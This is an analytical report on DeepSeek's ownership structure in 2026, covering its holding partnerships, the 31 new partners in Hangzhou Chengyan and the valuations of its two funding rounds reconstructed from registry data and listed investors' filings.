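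The Law on Partnerships lets limited partners transfer their interests to outsiders as their agreement provides, on 30 days' notice to the other partners, so a lock-up has to come from a contract. A five-year lock-up starting in June 2026 would end in June 2031, well after the stock market listing that Yicai reported DeepSeek was aiming for in 2027. The June 2026 start is an assumption, since neither Huxiu nor the June column gives a starting date.

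Outsiders can see who sits on the board, because a company has to file its directors' names, but not whether an investor has a right to nominate someone later. Such a right would normally be in the articles or an investment agreement.

The holding partnerships' agreements may be the most important unpublished documents for understanding who controls DeepSeek. The Law on Partnerships requires a limited partnership's agreement to set out when the partners can remove the executive partner and how they replace it. The register shows that Hangzhou Chengce runs both partnerships today, but the conditions for removing it could range from a simple vote of the investors to proof of serious misconduct. The agreements also determine matters such as whether Hangzhou Chengce must consult the investors before it votes on a sale of the company.

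Future filings could provide some evidence about the lock-up. If an investor sold its interest in Hangzhou Chengli before 2031, a new name would appear in that partnership's record. This would show that the lock-up had exceptions or was not as the press described it. An unchanged list of partners would be weaker evidence, because many of the partners are funds whose own investors could sell their interests without any change in the records of Hangzhou Chengli or the operating company.

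## Hangzhou Chengyan and its 31 new partners

The record of Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding partnership, lists the outside investors in the second round. The partnership was formed in August 2026, when DeepSeek was still seeking about 50 billion yuan. Its registered business is management and information consulting, according to Cailianshe's *31家公司入股梁文锋旗下公司* (2026), a news flash based on Qichacha data and published at 12:05 on 19 November. Until the investors joined, Hangzhou Chengyan's only partners were Liang and his company Hangzhou Chengce.

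| | Before | Since 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total registered contribution | 6,000 yuan | 3,438,979,000 yuan |
| Number of partners | 2 | 32 |
| Hangzhou Chengce | 5,000 yuan (83.33%) | 5,000 yuan (0.0001%) |
| Liang Wenfeng | 1,000 yuan (16.67%) | None |
| Outside investors | None | 3,438,974,000 yuan (99.9999%) |

Reports of the main changes draw on the official register as well as data services. China News Jingwei's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业* (2026) cites the register for the date, Liang's exit and the rise from 6,000 yuan to about 3.44 billion.

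Hangzhou Chengce's contribution probably stayed at 5,000 yuan, and its percentage fell only because the total grew about 573,000-fold. Liang must have withdrawn his 1,000 yuan or transferred it to one of the new partners.

### What the 3.44 billion yuan measures

The investors paid far more than the nominal total of 3.44 billion yuan. At that price for 17.265% of DeepSeek, the whole company would have been worth 19.9 billion yuan, less than half of the 51 billion it raised in June.

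The finances of one partner, a fund run by the venture capital firm Monolith, support the same conclusion. The fund's 7.1740% share of the partnership corresponds to a registered contribution of about 247 million yuan. It had raised 7.52 billion yuan by 21 October, all of it paid in, according to Eastmoney's *砺思资本旗下75.2亿元基金完成募集* (2026), which cites announcements by listed companies that invested in the fund. It would be odd to raise that much for a purchase that cost only 247 million yuan, but a fund can hold other investments, so this doesn't prove how much went to DeepSeek.

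The registered contributions are still useful as a count of shares. Because the outside partners' total is 1,000 times the partnership's capital in the operating company, each 1,000 yuan against a partner's name corresponds to one yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. TMTPost gives four of these contributions:

- Tencent has 328.949 million yuan, which corresponds to 328,949 yuan of DeepSeek's capital.
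- The appliance maker Midea and the phone maker vivo have 98.684 million yuan each, or 30% of Tencent's contribution.
- The electronics manufacturer Luxshare has 95.395 million yuan, or 29% of Tencent's.

None of the press reports explains the factor of 1,000. One effect is to make Hangzhou Chengce's interest negligible. If the partners had registered one yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's capital, Hangzhou Chengce's 5,000 yuan would have been 0.145% of the partnership.

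### The full list of partners

The partnership percentages below come from Yang, and Zhidx published the same ones from Qichacha. Most names are in the shortened form used by the press. The last column shows each partner's indirect (look-through) share of DeepSeek, which is its partnership percentage multiplied by 17.265%.

| Registered name | Group behind it | Share of partnership | Share of DeepSeek |
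|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Hengxiu (上海珩岫) | Tencent | 9.5653% | 1.65% |
| China Mobile Investment (中移投资控股) | China Mobile | 7.6522% | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities Investment (中信证券投资) | CITIC Securities | 7.6522% | 1.32% |
| Tianjin Lisi Xingshen (天津砺思星深) | Monolith | 7.1740% | 1.24% |
| Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan (厦门时代怡远) | CATL | 4.9198% | 0.85% |
| Qingdao Chengxin Zhida (青岛城鑫致达) | China Life's private equity arm | 4.7826% | 0.83% |
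| Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan (厦门时代深远) | CATL | 4.4410% | 0.77% |
| Hangzhou Yuanfeng Panrui (杭州源峰磐睿) | CPE Yuanfeng, private equity | 3.3479% | 0.58% |
| Ningbo Zhixing Yueheng (宁波智兴悦恒) | Loyal Valley Capital | 3.3479% | 0.58% |
| Boyu Xiaohe (博裕肖河) | Boyu Capital | 3.3479% | 0.58% |
| Shixiang Shangshi (拾象尚势) | Shixiang, venture capital | 3.3479% | 0.58% |
| Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1 (杭州石溪兆易一号) | Shixi Capital, linked to GigaDevice | about 3.348% | 0.58% |
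| Tianjin Yuncheng (天津云程) | IDG Capital | 3.3236% | 0.57% |
| Meituan Longzhu (美团龙珠) | Meituan | 2.8696% | 0.50% |
| China Telecom (中国电信) | China Telecom | 2.8696% | 0.50% |
| Vivo Mobile Communication (维沃移动通信) | vivo | 2.8696% | 0.50% |
| Midea Investment (美的投资) | Midea | 2.8696% | 0.50% |
| Tianjin Gaorong Changying (天津高榕长赢) | Gaorong, venture capital | 2.8696% | 0.50% |
| Hangzhou Junlian Jiatu (杭州君联嘉途) | Legend Capital | 2.8696% | 0.50% |
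| Lizhen Precision (立臻精密智造) | Luxshare | 2.7739% | 0.48% |
| Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang (杭州雷火万相) | NetEase | 2.3913% | 0.41% |
| Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui (嘉兴聚源曜辉) | China Fortune-Tech, linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.5974% | 0.28% |
| Shanghai Kehui (上海科慧) | Ctrip, travel booking | 1.4348% | 0.25% |
| GigaDevice (兆易创新) | GigaDevice | 1.4348% | 0.25% |
| Hengdian Baihui (横店柏晖) | Hengdian, a Zhejiang conglomerate | 1.4348% | 0.25% |
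| Jiaxing Hongzhuo Keqing (嘉兴弘卓科擎) | Hongzhuo Capital | 1.4348% | 0.25% |
| CICC HBIS fund (中金河钢) | The investment bank CICC and the steelmaker HBIS | 1.4348% | 0.25% |
| Xingyin Information (行吟信息) | Xiaohongshu, known abroad as Rednote | 0.9565% | 0.17% |
| Zhejiang Geely Industrial Investment (吉利产投) | The carmaker Geely | 0.9565% | 0.17% |
| CICC Pucheng (中金浦成) | CICC | 0.4783% | 0.08% |
| Fujian Shidai Zeyuan (福建时代泽远) | CATL | 0.2045% | 0.04% |

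The press gave Shixi's share only as "over 3.3%". The other 30 new partners hold 96.6523% and Hangzhou Chengce holds 0.0001%, which leaves 3.3476% for Shixi. Its actual share is probably 3.3479%, the same as four other funds. The total would then be 100.0003%, and rounding explains the excess, so the list of partners is complete.

Most of the percentages are simple fractions of Tencent's. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each have 80% of Tencent's share, China Life's fund has half and Xiaohongshu has a tenth. This pattern would result if investors had subscribed round sums at a single price. The three CATL funds' individual percentages are irregular, but they add up to 9.5653%, the same as Tencent's, so the funds probably divided one allocation of that size.

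The 31 partners represent 28 investors if CATL's three funds are counted as one and CICC's two vehicles as another. The national AI fund, which invested directly, brings the total to 29, in line with the October reports of "nearly 30" investors.

The register does not always show which group is behind a partner. Ctrip controls Shanghai Kehui through contracts, for example, as Yang points out, so a search of shareholdings alone could miss the connection. CITIC Securities is easier to identify. It is an indirect owner of DeepSeek, and Chao News reports that DeepSeek has also hired it to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the hiring to National Business Daily.

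Tencent holds 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's look-through share of DeepSeek is 1.65%. This corresponds to 328,949 yuan of DeepSeek's 19,918,707 yuan of registered capital. Tencent acquired this share in the second round. It also invested in the first round through Hangzhou Chengli, as did CATL, NetEase and several of the venture capital firms, so their total stakes are larger than the table shows.

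### Following one chain into the Monolith fund

Many of the partners are funds with their own investors. The Monolith fund is the best documented, because listed companies announced their investments in it.

Cao Xi, a former partner at Sequoia China, and Tim Wang, formerly of Boyu, founded Monolith. The fund dates from May 2026 and has a seven-year term, according to Yao's *豪掷15亿元做LP，知乎要投AI与机器人* (2026). It is a blind pool, meaning investors commit money before the manager tells them which companies it will invest in. Its stated targets were AI models, AI infrastructure, robotics and applications. Yao estimated in September that it was aiming for about 5 billion yuan, but it closed in October at 7.52 billion. Yang puts the fund's investment in DeepSeek at about 7.5 billion, which would be nearly all of its money.

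The largest known backer is Zhihu, a question-and-answer site listed in Hong Kong, which committed 1.5 billion yuan through a subsidiary. On 23 November Zhihu announced that the fund had indirectly acquired a "low single-digit" percentage of DeepSeek and that Zhihu held less than 30% of the fund (Gelonghui's *知乎-W(02390.HK)通过基金间接投资DeepSeek* (2026)). Dahe Cailifang's *知乎间接投资DeepSeek* (2026) links the DeepSeek stake to the fund's 7.174% holding in Hangzhou Chengyan.

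The figures agree. The fund's look-through share of 1.24% is a low single-digit percentage, and 1.5 billion yuan is 19.9% of 7.52 billion. If Zhihu's interest in the fund is proportional to its commitment, it indirectly owns about 0.25% of DeepSeek. The announcement is stronger evidence than the anonymous October leaks because a listed company is answerable for what it tells its shareholders.

Yang counts 13 listed companies among the fund's backers. Besides Zhihu, the article names the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue, Zijin Mining, Lettall Electronics, the chip designer MetaX and the game company Perfect World. Eastmoney adds the supplement maker By-Health and two energy companies that had announced plans to invest, GCL Energy Technology and Jinko Power. If both invested, these companies account for ten of the 13.

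Eastmoney gives amounts for three of them. Lettall paid in 95 million yuan and By-Health 50 million, while Perfect World committed 50 million. Together with Zhihu's 1.5 billion, these amounts total 1.695 billion yuan, or 22.5% of the fund.

Outsiders can look up the rest of the fund's direct partners, because it is a partnership with its own register entry. How much they can learn about who is behind each partner depends on its legal form. A listed company publishes its main shareholders, and another partnership has its own list of partners. A private fund set up purely by contract has no entry in the business register, so the public cannot see who invested in it. The register also does not show whether a partner holds its interest on someone else's behalf, or what fees and share of profits the manager takes. The small Fuzhou fund whose marketing material leaked in August would probably have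 added another layer of ownership, with its own fees.

### How DeepSeek chose its investors

Investors wanted to buy more than DeepSeek was willing to sell, according to Yang's sources. DeepSeek vetted the people behind each fund and also looked for investors whose businesses could work with its own.

Tencent, CATL, NetEase, Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang returned from the first round and together hold 38.7% of the partnership. But Loyal Valley and Shixiang received exactly the same share as CPE Yuanfeng and Boyu, which Yang does not list among the returning firms, and IDG received slightly less. The first-round investors' priority seems to have secured them a place in the second round more than a larger allocation, though Monolith may be an exception. JD.com, which took part in the first round, is not on the new list under its own name.

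The industrial companies that had to invest through another firm's fund took on an extra layer of fees and a less direct connection to DeepSeek. Because they weren't listed as partners themselves, the arrangement also helped keep the partnership at 32 partners, below the legal limit of 50.

Yang does not explain the rule that kept one state-backed investor out of the structure. A state body might have such a rule because, as a limited partner without a vote in DeepSeek, it would be accountable for public money that it could do little to protect. The national AI fund avoided this problem by buying its shares directly. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek offered other state investors the same option in the second round.

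Yang reports that some other investors calculated their expected return after tax and other costs and decided to wait. Among those who joined, most industrial investors were interested in working with DeepSeek, and some of the internet platforms are due to begin joint projects with it. Many investors also wanted to support Chinese AI models.

### Can the 27% state share be rebuilt?

The October reports said state investors took 27% of the second round, and Yicai repeated the figure in November. The table can be used to check this figure if everyone paid the same price. Hangzhou Chengyan took 99.07% of the new capital and the national AI fund took the remaining 0.93%, so each partner's share of the whole round is slightly smaller than its share of the partnership.

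| State-backed investor | Share of the whole round |
|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.58% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.58% |
| China Life's fund | 4.74% |
| China Telecom | 2.84% |
| CICC's two vehicles | 1.90% |
| National AI fund | 0.93% |
| Total | 25.57% |

The total is about 1.4 percentage points below the reported figure. Adding the fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker with large state shareholders, brings the total to 27.1%, so the reported figure may have included that fund.

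State money inside the venture capital funds could also close the gap. In July Ye examined the separate fund that Monolith used in the first round. Investment funds belonging to Zhejiang province and Beijing, a fund tied to the Shanghai United Media Group, a Beijing science-park developer and a state-controlled company in Suzhou together held 21.0% of it. If state investors hold the same share of Monolith's second-round fund, they account for another 1.5% of the round, which also gives a total of 27.1%. Counting both the SMIC-linked fund and this money gives 28.6%.

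The 27% is therefore plausible, but the table doesn't show which investors the original source counted. A full count of public money would probably be higher, because other funds on the list may also have state backers. Wei's *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局* (2026), an article on the investment news site ChinaVenture, traced about 3.55 billion yuan across the two rounds to investors connected with Zhejiang. They included the billionaire Zhong Shanshan, local state funds and private companies that Hengdian brought together. Wei warns that this total mixes commitments to funds at different levels with amounts set aside for DeepSeek, so it can't simply be added to the state share.

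The table gives another reason to think the 26.5% reported for venture capital covers both rounds. Monolith, CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Boyu, Shixiang, IDG, Gaorong and Legend Capital alone account for 29.4% of the second round, so 26.5% is too low to be venture capital's share of that round unless the source classified one of those eight firms differently.

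## How listed investors' announcements supply the missing price

The register shows what share of DeepSeek each investor holds, but not what anyone paid. Some of the money came from listed companies, which have to announce certain investments. If one of them discloses both the amount it invested and the stake it bought, dividing the amount by the stake gives a valuation of the whole company. This is a post-money valuation if the stake is measured after the round.

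In July 2026, three listed companies published such figures about DeepSeek's first round: the luggage maker Anhui Korrun (开润股份), the supplement maker By-Health (汤臣倍健) and the medical electronics maker Andon Health (九安医疗, also known as Jiuan Medical). All three had invested through venture capital funds. The Reuters report *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around 52 billion* (Baptista, 2026) described Korrun's filing as rare public evidence of the price of a round that DeepSeek had never announced.

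### The filings on the Monolith fund

Korrun and By-Health invested through the same fund, which Monolith had set up in May. Both companies announced their investments on 1 June without naming DeepSeek. By-Health's *关于与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026) gives the amount as 130 million yuan and refers only to "the target project". By-Health withheld the name under rules that allow delayed disclosure, because the deal was competitive and its outcome uncertain. Korrun's *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026) reports a 40 million yuan contribution to a fund that would invest in artificial intelligence.

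At that point investors had committed only 680 million yuan to the fund, but it had grown to 2.9 billion by the time it invested. Korrun's June filing lists two other backers, a Zhejiang state fund with 200 million yuan and a fund linked to Huatai Securities with 100 million. In July Ye reported that they held 6.8966% and 3.4483% of the Monolith fund. Dividing either backer's amount by its percentage gives the same total of 2.9 billion yuan.

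The fund's investors had paid in full by 17 June, according to Reuters, about four weeks before the register recorded DeepSeek's new capital. Korrun learned on 15 July that the investment was complete and published the details the next evening. Securities Times' *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026) reports that the fund had put all 2.9 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengli, the holding partnership for the first round, giving the fund an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. This implies a valuation of about 350.9 billion yuan (2.9 billion yuan / 0.8265%).

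Korrun had to file another announcement on 17 July because its shares had outperformed the market by more than 30% in three trading days. *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026) repeats that the company invested 40 million yuan and indirectly holds 0.0114% of DeepSeek. The investment was about 1% of Korrun's market value.

### Rounding and the 325 billion figure

By-Health announced on 16 July that it had invested 130 million yuan for 0.04% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 325 billion yuan. Andon Health invested 750 million yuan for about 0.21%. The table shows the valuation each investment implies and the range of valuations consistent with the rounded percentage.

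| Investor | Money (yuan) | Share of DeepSeek | Implied valuation (billion yuan) | Range allowed by rounding (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith fund, from Korrun | 2.9 billion | 0.8265% | 350.88 | 350.86 to 350.90 |
| Korrun | 40 million | 0.0114% | 350.9 | 349.3 to 352.4 |
| By-Health | 130 million | 0.04% | 325.0 | 288.9 to 371.4 |
| Andon Health | 750 million | about 0.21% | 357.1 | 348.8 to 365.9 |

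By-Health's percentage has only one significant digit. It could stand for anything from 0.035% to 0.045%, so it barely narrows down the valuation.

The gap between 325 billion and 351 billion yuan comes entirely from rounding. By-Health supplied 130 million of the fund's 2,900 million yuan, and that proportion of 0.8265% is 0.037%, which rounds to 0.04%. The business news outlet Jiemian, in *或超3250亿元！上市公司公告意外“曝光”DeepSeek估值* (2026), suggested either rounding or differences between the intermediate funds as the cause, but By-Health and Korrun used the same fund. Their announcements describe the same purchase at the same price, although several outlets printed 325 billion to 351 billion as the range of DeepSeek's likely value.

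Journalists mostly left Andon Health's figures out of their calculations. Yicai's *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* (2026) explained that the company had not disclosed how much it had actually paid in, so its percentage could not be used to calculate a valuation. Yet the same article reports that Andon Health's Hong Kong subsidiary had contributed 750 million yuan and completed its payment. The resulting valuation of 357 billion yuan is a better estimate than By-Health's, and its range includes the Korrun figure.

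Andon Health's numbers deserve less weight than Korrun's because they cover only the first step of the investment. Andon Health's *Announcement on Abnormal Stock Trading Fluctuations* (2026) gives the amount that its subsidiary invested through a fund called Tianjin Shixiang. Korrun's announcement also gives the amount that the Monolith fund passed on to Hangzhou Chengli. The amount invested in a fund can differ from the amount it passes on because funds have costs.

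### Money that stays in the fund

By-Health planned to put 72.1 million yuan into another venture fund, Haitang Tonghui, to invest 70 million in an unnamed project, according to its April filing, *关于与专业投资机构共同投资暨关联交易的公告* (2026). Andon Health put 103 million into the same fund for an indirect investment of 100 million, according to its *Announcement on Participating in Fund Subscription and Related Party Transaction*. Both companies' contributions were 3% more than the amount due to reach the project.

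Dividing the larger sum, which includes an allowance for costs, by the share obtained would overstate the valuation by 3%, or about 10 billion yuan for a company the size of DeepSeek. If Andon Health's 750 million yuan included the same allowance, about 728 million went into DeepSeek and the implied valuation falls from 357 billion to 347 billion. Rounding alone makes the valuation uncertain by more than this 10 billion yuan difference, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether the 750 million included fees.

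The Korrun calculation avoids this error because the whole 2.9 billion yuan went into Hangzhou Chengli. Korrun's June filing provides for the fund's management fee, without giving the rate, and allows the manager to set money aside for expenses. The fund will presumably pay these costs from later proceeds or from separate payments by its investors.

The manager also takes part of any profit. Under the fund's agreement, each investor first gets back its contribution and then a simple return of 8% a year. The manager then receives a catch-up payment and a share of what remains. These terms do not change the price the fund paid for its stake.

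AI普瑞斯 also cautioned in July that Korrun's filing did not specify whether the fund had bought new shares, existing shares or some other right, so the result was only an implied value. The register removes much of this doubt. The registered contributions of Ningbo Cheng'en and Liang stayed the same in July while the total rose, so Hangzhou Chengli must have received new capital, and the money went to DeepSeek rather than to a seller.

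The valuation is still based on the price of a small stake, applied to the whole company. The buyers also agreed to that price with limited information. Korrun left DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit out of its announcement, saying they were trade secrets. An investor who took part in the funding talks but stayed out of the round told Yicai that DeepSeek had disclosed too little about its commercial plans and how investors could eventually sell their stakes.

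### The price of one yuan of capital

The Korrun figure implies a price for the first round. DeepSeek had 16,447,496 yuan of registered capital after the July increase, so a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan is about 21,333 yuan per yuan of registered capital.

At that price, the 15 million yuan of capital that existed before the increase was worth 320 billion yuan, which is the pre-money valuation. The round number suggests that DeepSeek and its investors negotiated this figure, and that 350.88 billion is just that figure plus the new money.

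The new money is 1,447,496 × 21,333, or about 30.9 billion yuan. The table compares this with the amounts the press reported for individual investors before any of the announcements. Hangzhou Chengli's reported total consists of 10 billion yuan from Tencent, 5 billion from CATL and its affiliates, 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG, and 1.5 billion each from Loyal Valley and Shixiang.

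| Shareholder | New capital in July (yuan) | Cost at 21,333 yuan each | Amount reported by the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Chengli | about 1,401,560 | 29.90 billion | about 30 billion |
| National AI fund | about 45,940 | 0.98 billion | about 0.98 billion |
| Total | 1,447,496 | 30.88 billion | about 31 billion |

The figures agree very closely. Monolith's fund invested 2.9 billion yuan rather than 3 billion, and with that correction the reported amounts for Hangzhou Chengli also add up to 29.9 billion. The national AI fund is the more independent check because it holds its stake directly and had no part in the Monolith fund. It evidently paid the same price as the other investors.

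### Liang's missing 20 billion yuan

The press put the first round at about 51 billion yuan, some 20 billion more than the July increase accounts for. Liang reportedly invested almost exactly that difference.

Liang's money did not go through Hangzhou Chengli. According to Ye, the Monolith fund held 9.70% of that partnership for its 2.9 billion yuan, so the partners had put in about 29.9 billion in total. If Liang had added another 20 billion on the same terms, the fund's share would have been 5.8%. The outside investors' reported contributions account for the 29.9 billion, so Liang has little or no economic interest in the partnership.

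Liang also did not take new capital directly in July. The April increase is the obvious alternative, because Liang subscribed all of it. The first reports of the fundraising also appeared in April. DoNews' *DeepSeek公司近期增资至1500万* (2026) reported the increase alongside the completion of the first round, but it gives only the rise in registered capital, not what Liang paid for it.

If Liang paid 20 billion yuan for those 5 million yuan of capital, he paid 4,000 yuan for each yuan of capital, which implies a post-money valuation of 60 billion yuan. That price is less than a fifth of what outside investors paid three months later. At the July price, 5 million yuan of capital would have cost about 107 billion yuan, and 20 billion yuan would have bought 937,500 yuan of capital.

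The low price is easier to understand because most of the dilution fell on Liang's own earlier stake, which was about 84% of the company. The other owners of Ningbo Cheng'en would have had more reason to object, since the April increase reduced their combined share of DeepSeek from about 15.7% to 10.5%.

The April capital increase is the best candidate for when Liang put in the 20 billion yuan, because it is the only increase that year in which he took part, but this is an inference from timing. He might have paid only the nominal 5 million yuan in April and then lent the company the 20 billion, or added it to the capital reserve without taking new registered capital. Neither would have changed the shareholder list. He might also have promised the money for a later date.

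The timing of Liang's investment determines whether the 320 billion yuan valuation includes his money. If he had already invested, the outside investors were valuing a company that held up to 20 billion yuan of new cash, and they valued the rest at about 300 billion. If he invested later, the 320 billion did not include his money.

Combining a total from the press with a single registry change can produce the wrong valuation. The July increase gave its subscribers 8.80% of DeepSeek. Dividing the reported 51 billion yuan by 8.80% gives a valuation of about 580 billion yuan, roughly 65% too high, because the 51 billion includes money that bought none of that stake. Before dividing the reported size of the second round by the new capital's share in the November increase, a reader needs to check whether all of that money bought the new capital.

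### Pricing the second round

The same method can be used to price the second round if a listed investor publishes the amount invested and a sufficiently exact percentage stake. Many listed companies hold indirect interests in DeepSeek. For the first round alone, Securities Times counted more than 20, including CATL, the liquor maker Yanghe and several large banks, in addition to the three that had made announcements. Most of these interests are too small or too indirect to give a useful price.

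By-Health's investment shows how rounding can obscure DeepSeek's valuation. The company paid 50 million yuan into Monolith's second-round fund. Even if all of that went into DeepSeek at a valuation of 600 billion yuan, By-Health's stake would be only 0.0083%. Rounded to two decimal places, the stake would be 0.01%, which fits any valuation from about 333 billion yuan to 1 trillion. Four decimal places would narrow the range to roughly 599 billion to 606 billion.

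Rounding matters less for larger stakes. A purchase price for GigaDevice's look-through share of about 0.25% would give the valuation to within about 2%, even with the share rounded to two decimal places. For China Mobile's 1.32%, the margin would be about 0.4%. Investors that joined Hangzhou Chengyan without a venture fund in between also avoid the fund's fees, but a price covering shares from both rounds would first have to be split by round.

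Zhihu's November announcement is a poor source for the price because it gives the stake that Monolith's second-round fund holds in DeepSeek only as a "low single-digit" percentage. If that means 1% to 3%, and the fund spent all of its 7.52 billion yuan on DeepSeek, the valuation would be between about 250 billion and 750 billion yuan.

The register gives a more exact share, but the amount spent is harder to establish than it was in July. Monolith set up its first-round fund for one investment, and Korrun confirmed that all the fund's money had gone into that investment. The second-round fund can also invest elsewhere, so its size is only an upper limit on what it paid for its DeepSeek stake.

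## Working out the size of the round and the valuation

Zhihu's announcement and the size of Monolith's fund are not enough to work out the price of the second round, so it has to come from press reports. Tencent is the best starting point because both figures needed for the calculation are available. Zhidx, summarising The Information's October leak, put Tencent's payment at 10 billion yuan, and the register records Tencent's exact contribution to Hangzhou Chengyan.

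### From Tencent's payment to a valuation

The price follows in two steps:

1. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for the 328.949 million yuan of registered contribution listed by TMTPost, or 30.4 yuan for each registered yuan in the partnership.
2. Every 1,000 yuan registered in the partnership corresponds to one yuan of DeepSeek's own registered capital. One yuan of DeepSeek's capital therefore cost about 30,400 yuan, and all but one yuan of that is premium.

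If every investor paid this price, the rest is multiplication.

| Part of DeepSeek's capital | Registered capital (yuan) | Value at 30,400 yuan each (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Old capital (pre-money valuation) | 16,447,496 | 500.0 |
| New capital of Hangzhou Chengyan | 3,438,974 | 104.5 |
| New capital of the national AI fund | 32,237 | 0.98 |
| All new capital (money raised) | 3,471,211 | 105.5 |
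| Enlarged capital (post-money valuation) | 19,918,707 | 605.5 |

The calculation used only one investor's payment, but it gives the same total raised as the leak, 105.5 billion yuan. It also gives a pre-money valuation of 500.0 billion yuan, a round number like the 320 billion that Korrun's filing implied for the first funding round.

The first-round price was 21,333 yuan per yuan of capital, so the price rose by 42.5% between the two rounds. The first-round price also allows an estimate of Tencent's total stake. Tencent's 10 billion yuan in that round would have bought about 468,750 yuan of capital, a third of what Hangzhou Chengli holds. *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology account 动察Beating, puts Tencent's share of that partnership at over 30%, which is consistent with this estimate. Adding the 328,949 yuan of capital from the second round gives Tencent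 about 4.0% of DeepSeek. Tencent paid 20 billion yuan for this stake, which is worth about 24.3 billion at the latest price.

### What the other investors would have paid

Applying the same price to each partner's percentage gives its payment. The table lists these payments beside the amounts from the October leak, most of which were ranges.

| Investor | Payment at 30,400 yuan (billion yuan) | Reported in October (billion yuan) |
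|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10.0 | 10 |
| CATL's three funds together | 10.0 | 10, including its chairman |
| China Mobile, CITIC Securities | 8.0 each | 2 to 8 each |
| Monolith | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| China Life's fund | 5.0 | 2 to 8 |
| Boyu | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Shixiang, Shixi | 3.5 each | No amount |
| IDG | 3.47 | 6.5 over both rounds |
| China Telecom | 3.0 | 2 to 8 |
| Meituan, vivo, Midea | 3.0 each | 1 to 3 each |
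| Gaorong, Legend Capital | 3.0 each | No amount |
| Luxshare | 2.9 | 1 to 3 |
| NetEase | 2.5 | No amount |
| CICC's two vehicles together | 2.0 | 2 to 8 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.67 | No amount |
| Ctrip | 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| GigaDevice, Hengdian, Hongzhuo | 1.5 each | No amount |
| Geely, Xiaohongshu | 1.0 each | 1 to 3 each |
| National AI fund (direct) | 0.98 | 1 |

Every calculated payment fits the leak. Zhidx lists the five state-backed institutions at 2 to 8 billion yuan, and their calculated payments range from 2.0 to 8.0 billion. It lists the seven industrial companies at 1 to 3 billion, and their payments range from 1.0 to 3.0 billion. IDG reportedly put 3 billion into the first round, and adding 3.47 billion brings its total to 6.47 billion.

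This is good evidence that the leaked list was genuine. The list leaked 18 days before the register change, when the partners' percentages were not yet public. An invented list would probably not have matched them.

Some earlier reports fit these figures less well. 动察Beating wrote in October that Liang had set a minimum of 5 billion yuan for direct investments in the round, and that Shixi planned to invest about that much. Most of the partners paid less than 5 billion, so any such minimum did not apply to the final list. Shixi's payment works out to 3.5 billion. GigaDevice, which founded Shixi, paid another 1.5 billion directly, so the 5 billion may have been a total for the two.

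By this calculation, the returning investors, including the national AI fund, provided 41.5 billion yuan, or 39% of the round. In mid-October, old and new investors had been expected to provide about half each, according to Ifeng Tech's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026), which relays a report in the business magazine Caijing.

### Why round payments are not enough

The payments are even rounder than the table shows. At a pre-money valuation of exactly 500 billion yuan, 10 billion would buy a fiftieth of the old capital, or 328,949.92 yuan. Tencent has 328,949. The same check works for the other exact contributions:

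- 3 billion yuan would buy 98,684.98 yuan of capital, and Midea and vivo have 98,684 each.
- 2.9 billion would buy 95,395.48, and Luxshare has 95,395.
- 0.98 billion would buy 32,237.09, and the national AI fund took 32,237.

All of them match to the yuan if DeepSeek simply dropped the fractions.

But these matches only establish the ratio of each payment to the valuation. If DeepSeek had been valued at 250 billion yuan and Tencent had paid 5 billion, Midea 1.5 billion and Luxshare 1.45 billion, the register would look the same and the payments would still be fairly round. Roundness can, however, rule out other valuations close to 500 billion. At 510 billion, Tencent would have paid 10.2 billion yuan, Midea 3.06 billion and Luxshare 2.958 billion, which are odd sums to agree on.

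A second price is therefore needed, though even an approximate one would rule out a valuation half or twice as large. Monolith's payment of 7.5 billion yuan could provide one. Monolith's 7.1740% share of the partnership corresponds to about 246,712 yuan of DeepSeek's capital, which again gives a price of 30,400 yuan per yuan of capital.

The next table shows the valuation that each reported figure implies. The ranges assume that outlets rounded payments to the nearest 0.1 billion yuan, the unit Chinese reports use, and the pre-money valuation to the nearest 10 billion yuan.

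| Reported figure | Implied post-money valuation (billion yuan) | Range allowed by rounding (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent paid 10 billion | 605.5 | 602.5 to 608.6 |
| Monolith paid 7.5 billion | 605.5 | 601.5 to 609.6 |
| Boyu paid 3.5 billion | 605.5 | 596.9 to 614.2 |
| The round raised 105.5 billion | 605.4 | 605.1 to 605.7 |
| The pre-money valuation was 500 billion | 605.5 | 599.5 to 611.6 |

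The first four figures come from the same leak, so they confirm one another less than they appear to in the table. The last has a different origin. Several people taking part in the deal told Caijing on 13 October that the pre-money valuation was still about 500 billion yuan, even though the round had doubled in size. An investor in one of the participating funds told STAR Market Daily that this was broadly correct but that the deal was still changing (*DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化*, 2026). DeepSeek's public relations department declined to comment. According to 动察Beating, Bloomberg also gave a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan on 22 October.

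DeepSeek doubled the round but kept the price fixed, which is unusual when demand is strong. An investment banker at a securities firm told STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek had chosen to let in more of the investors who missed the first round, and that a large cash reserve would mean fewer funding rounds later.

### An upper limit from Monolith's fund

The strongest check uses listed companies' announcements rather than anonymous sources. If Monolith's second-round fund spent all of its 7.52 billion yuan on its 246,712 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital, it paid 30,481 yuan for each yuan of capital, and the post-money valuation was 607.1 billion yuan. This valuation is an upper limit unless the fund borrowed or raised more money after closing.

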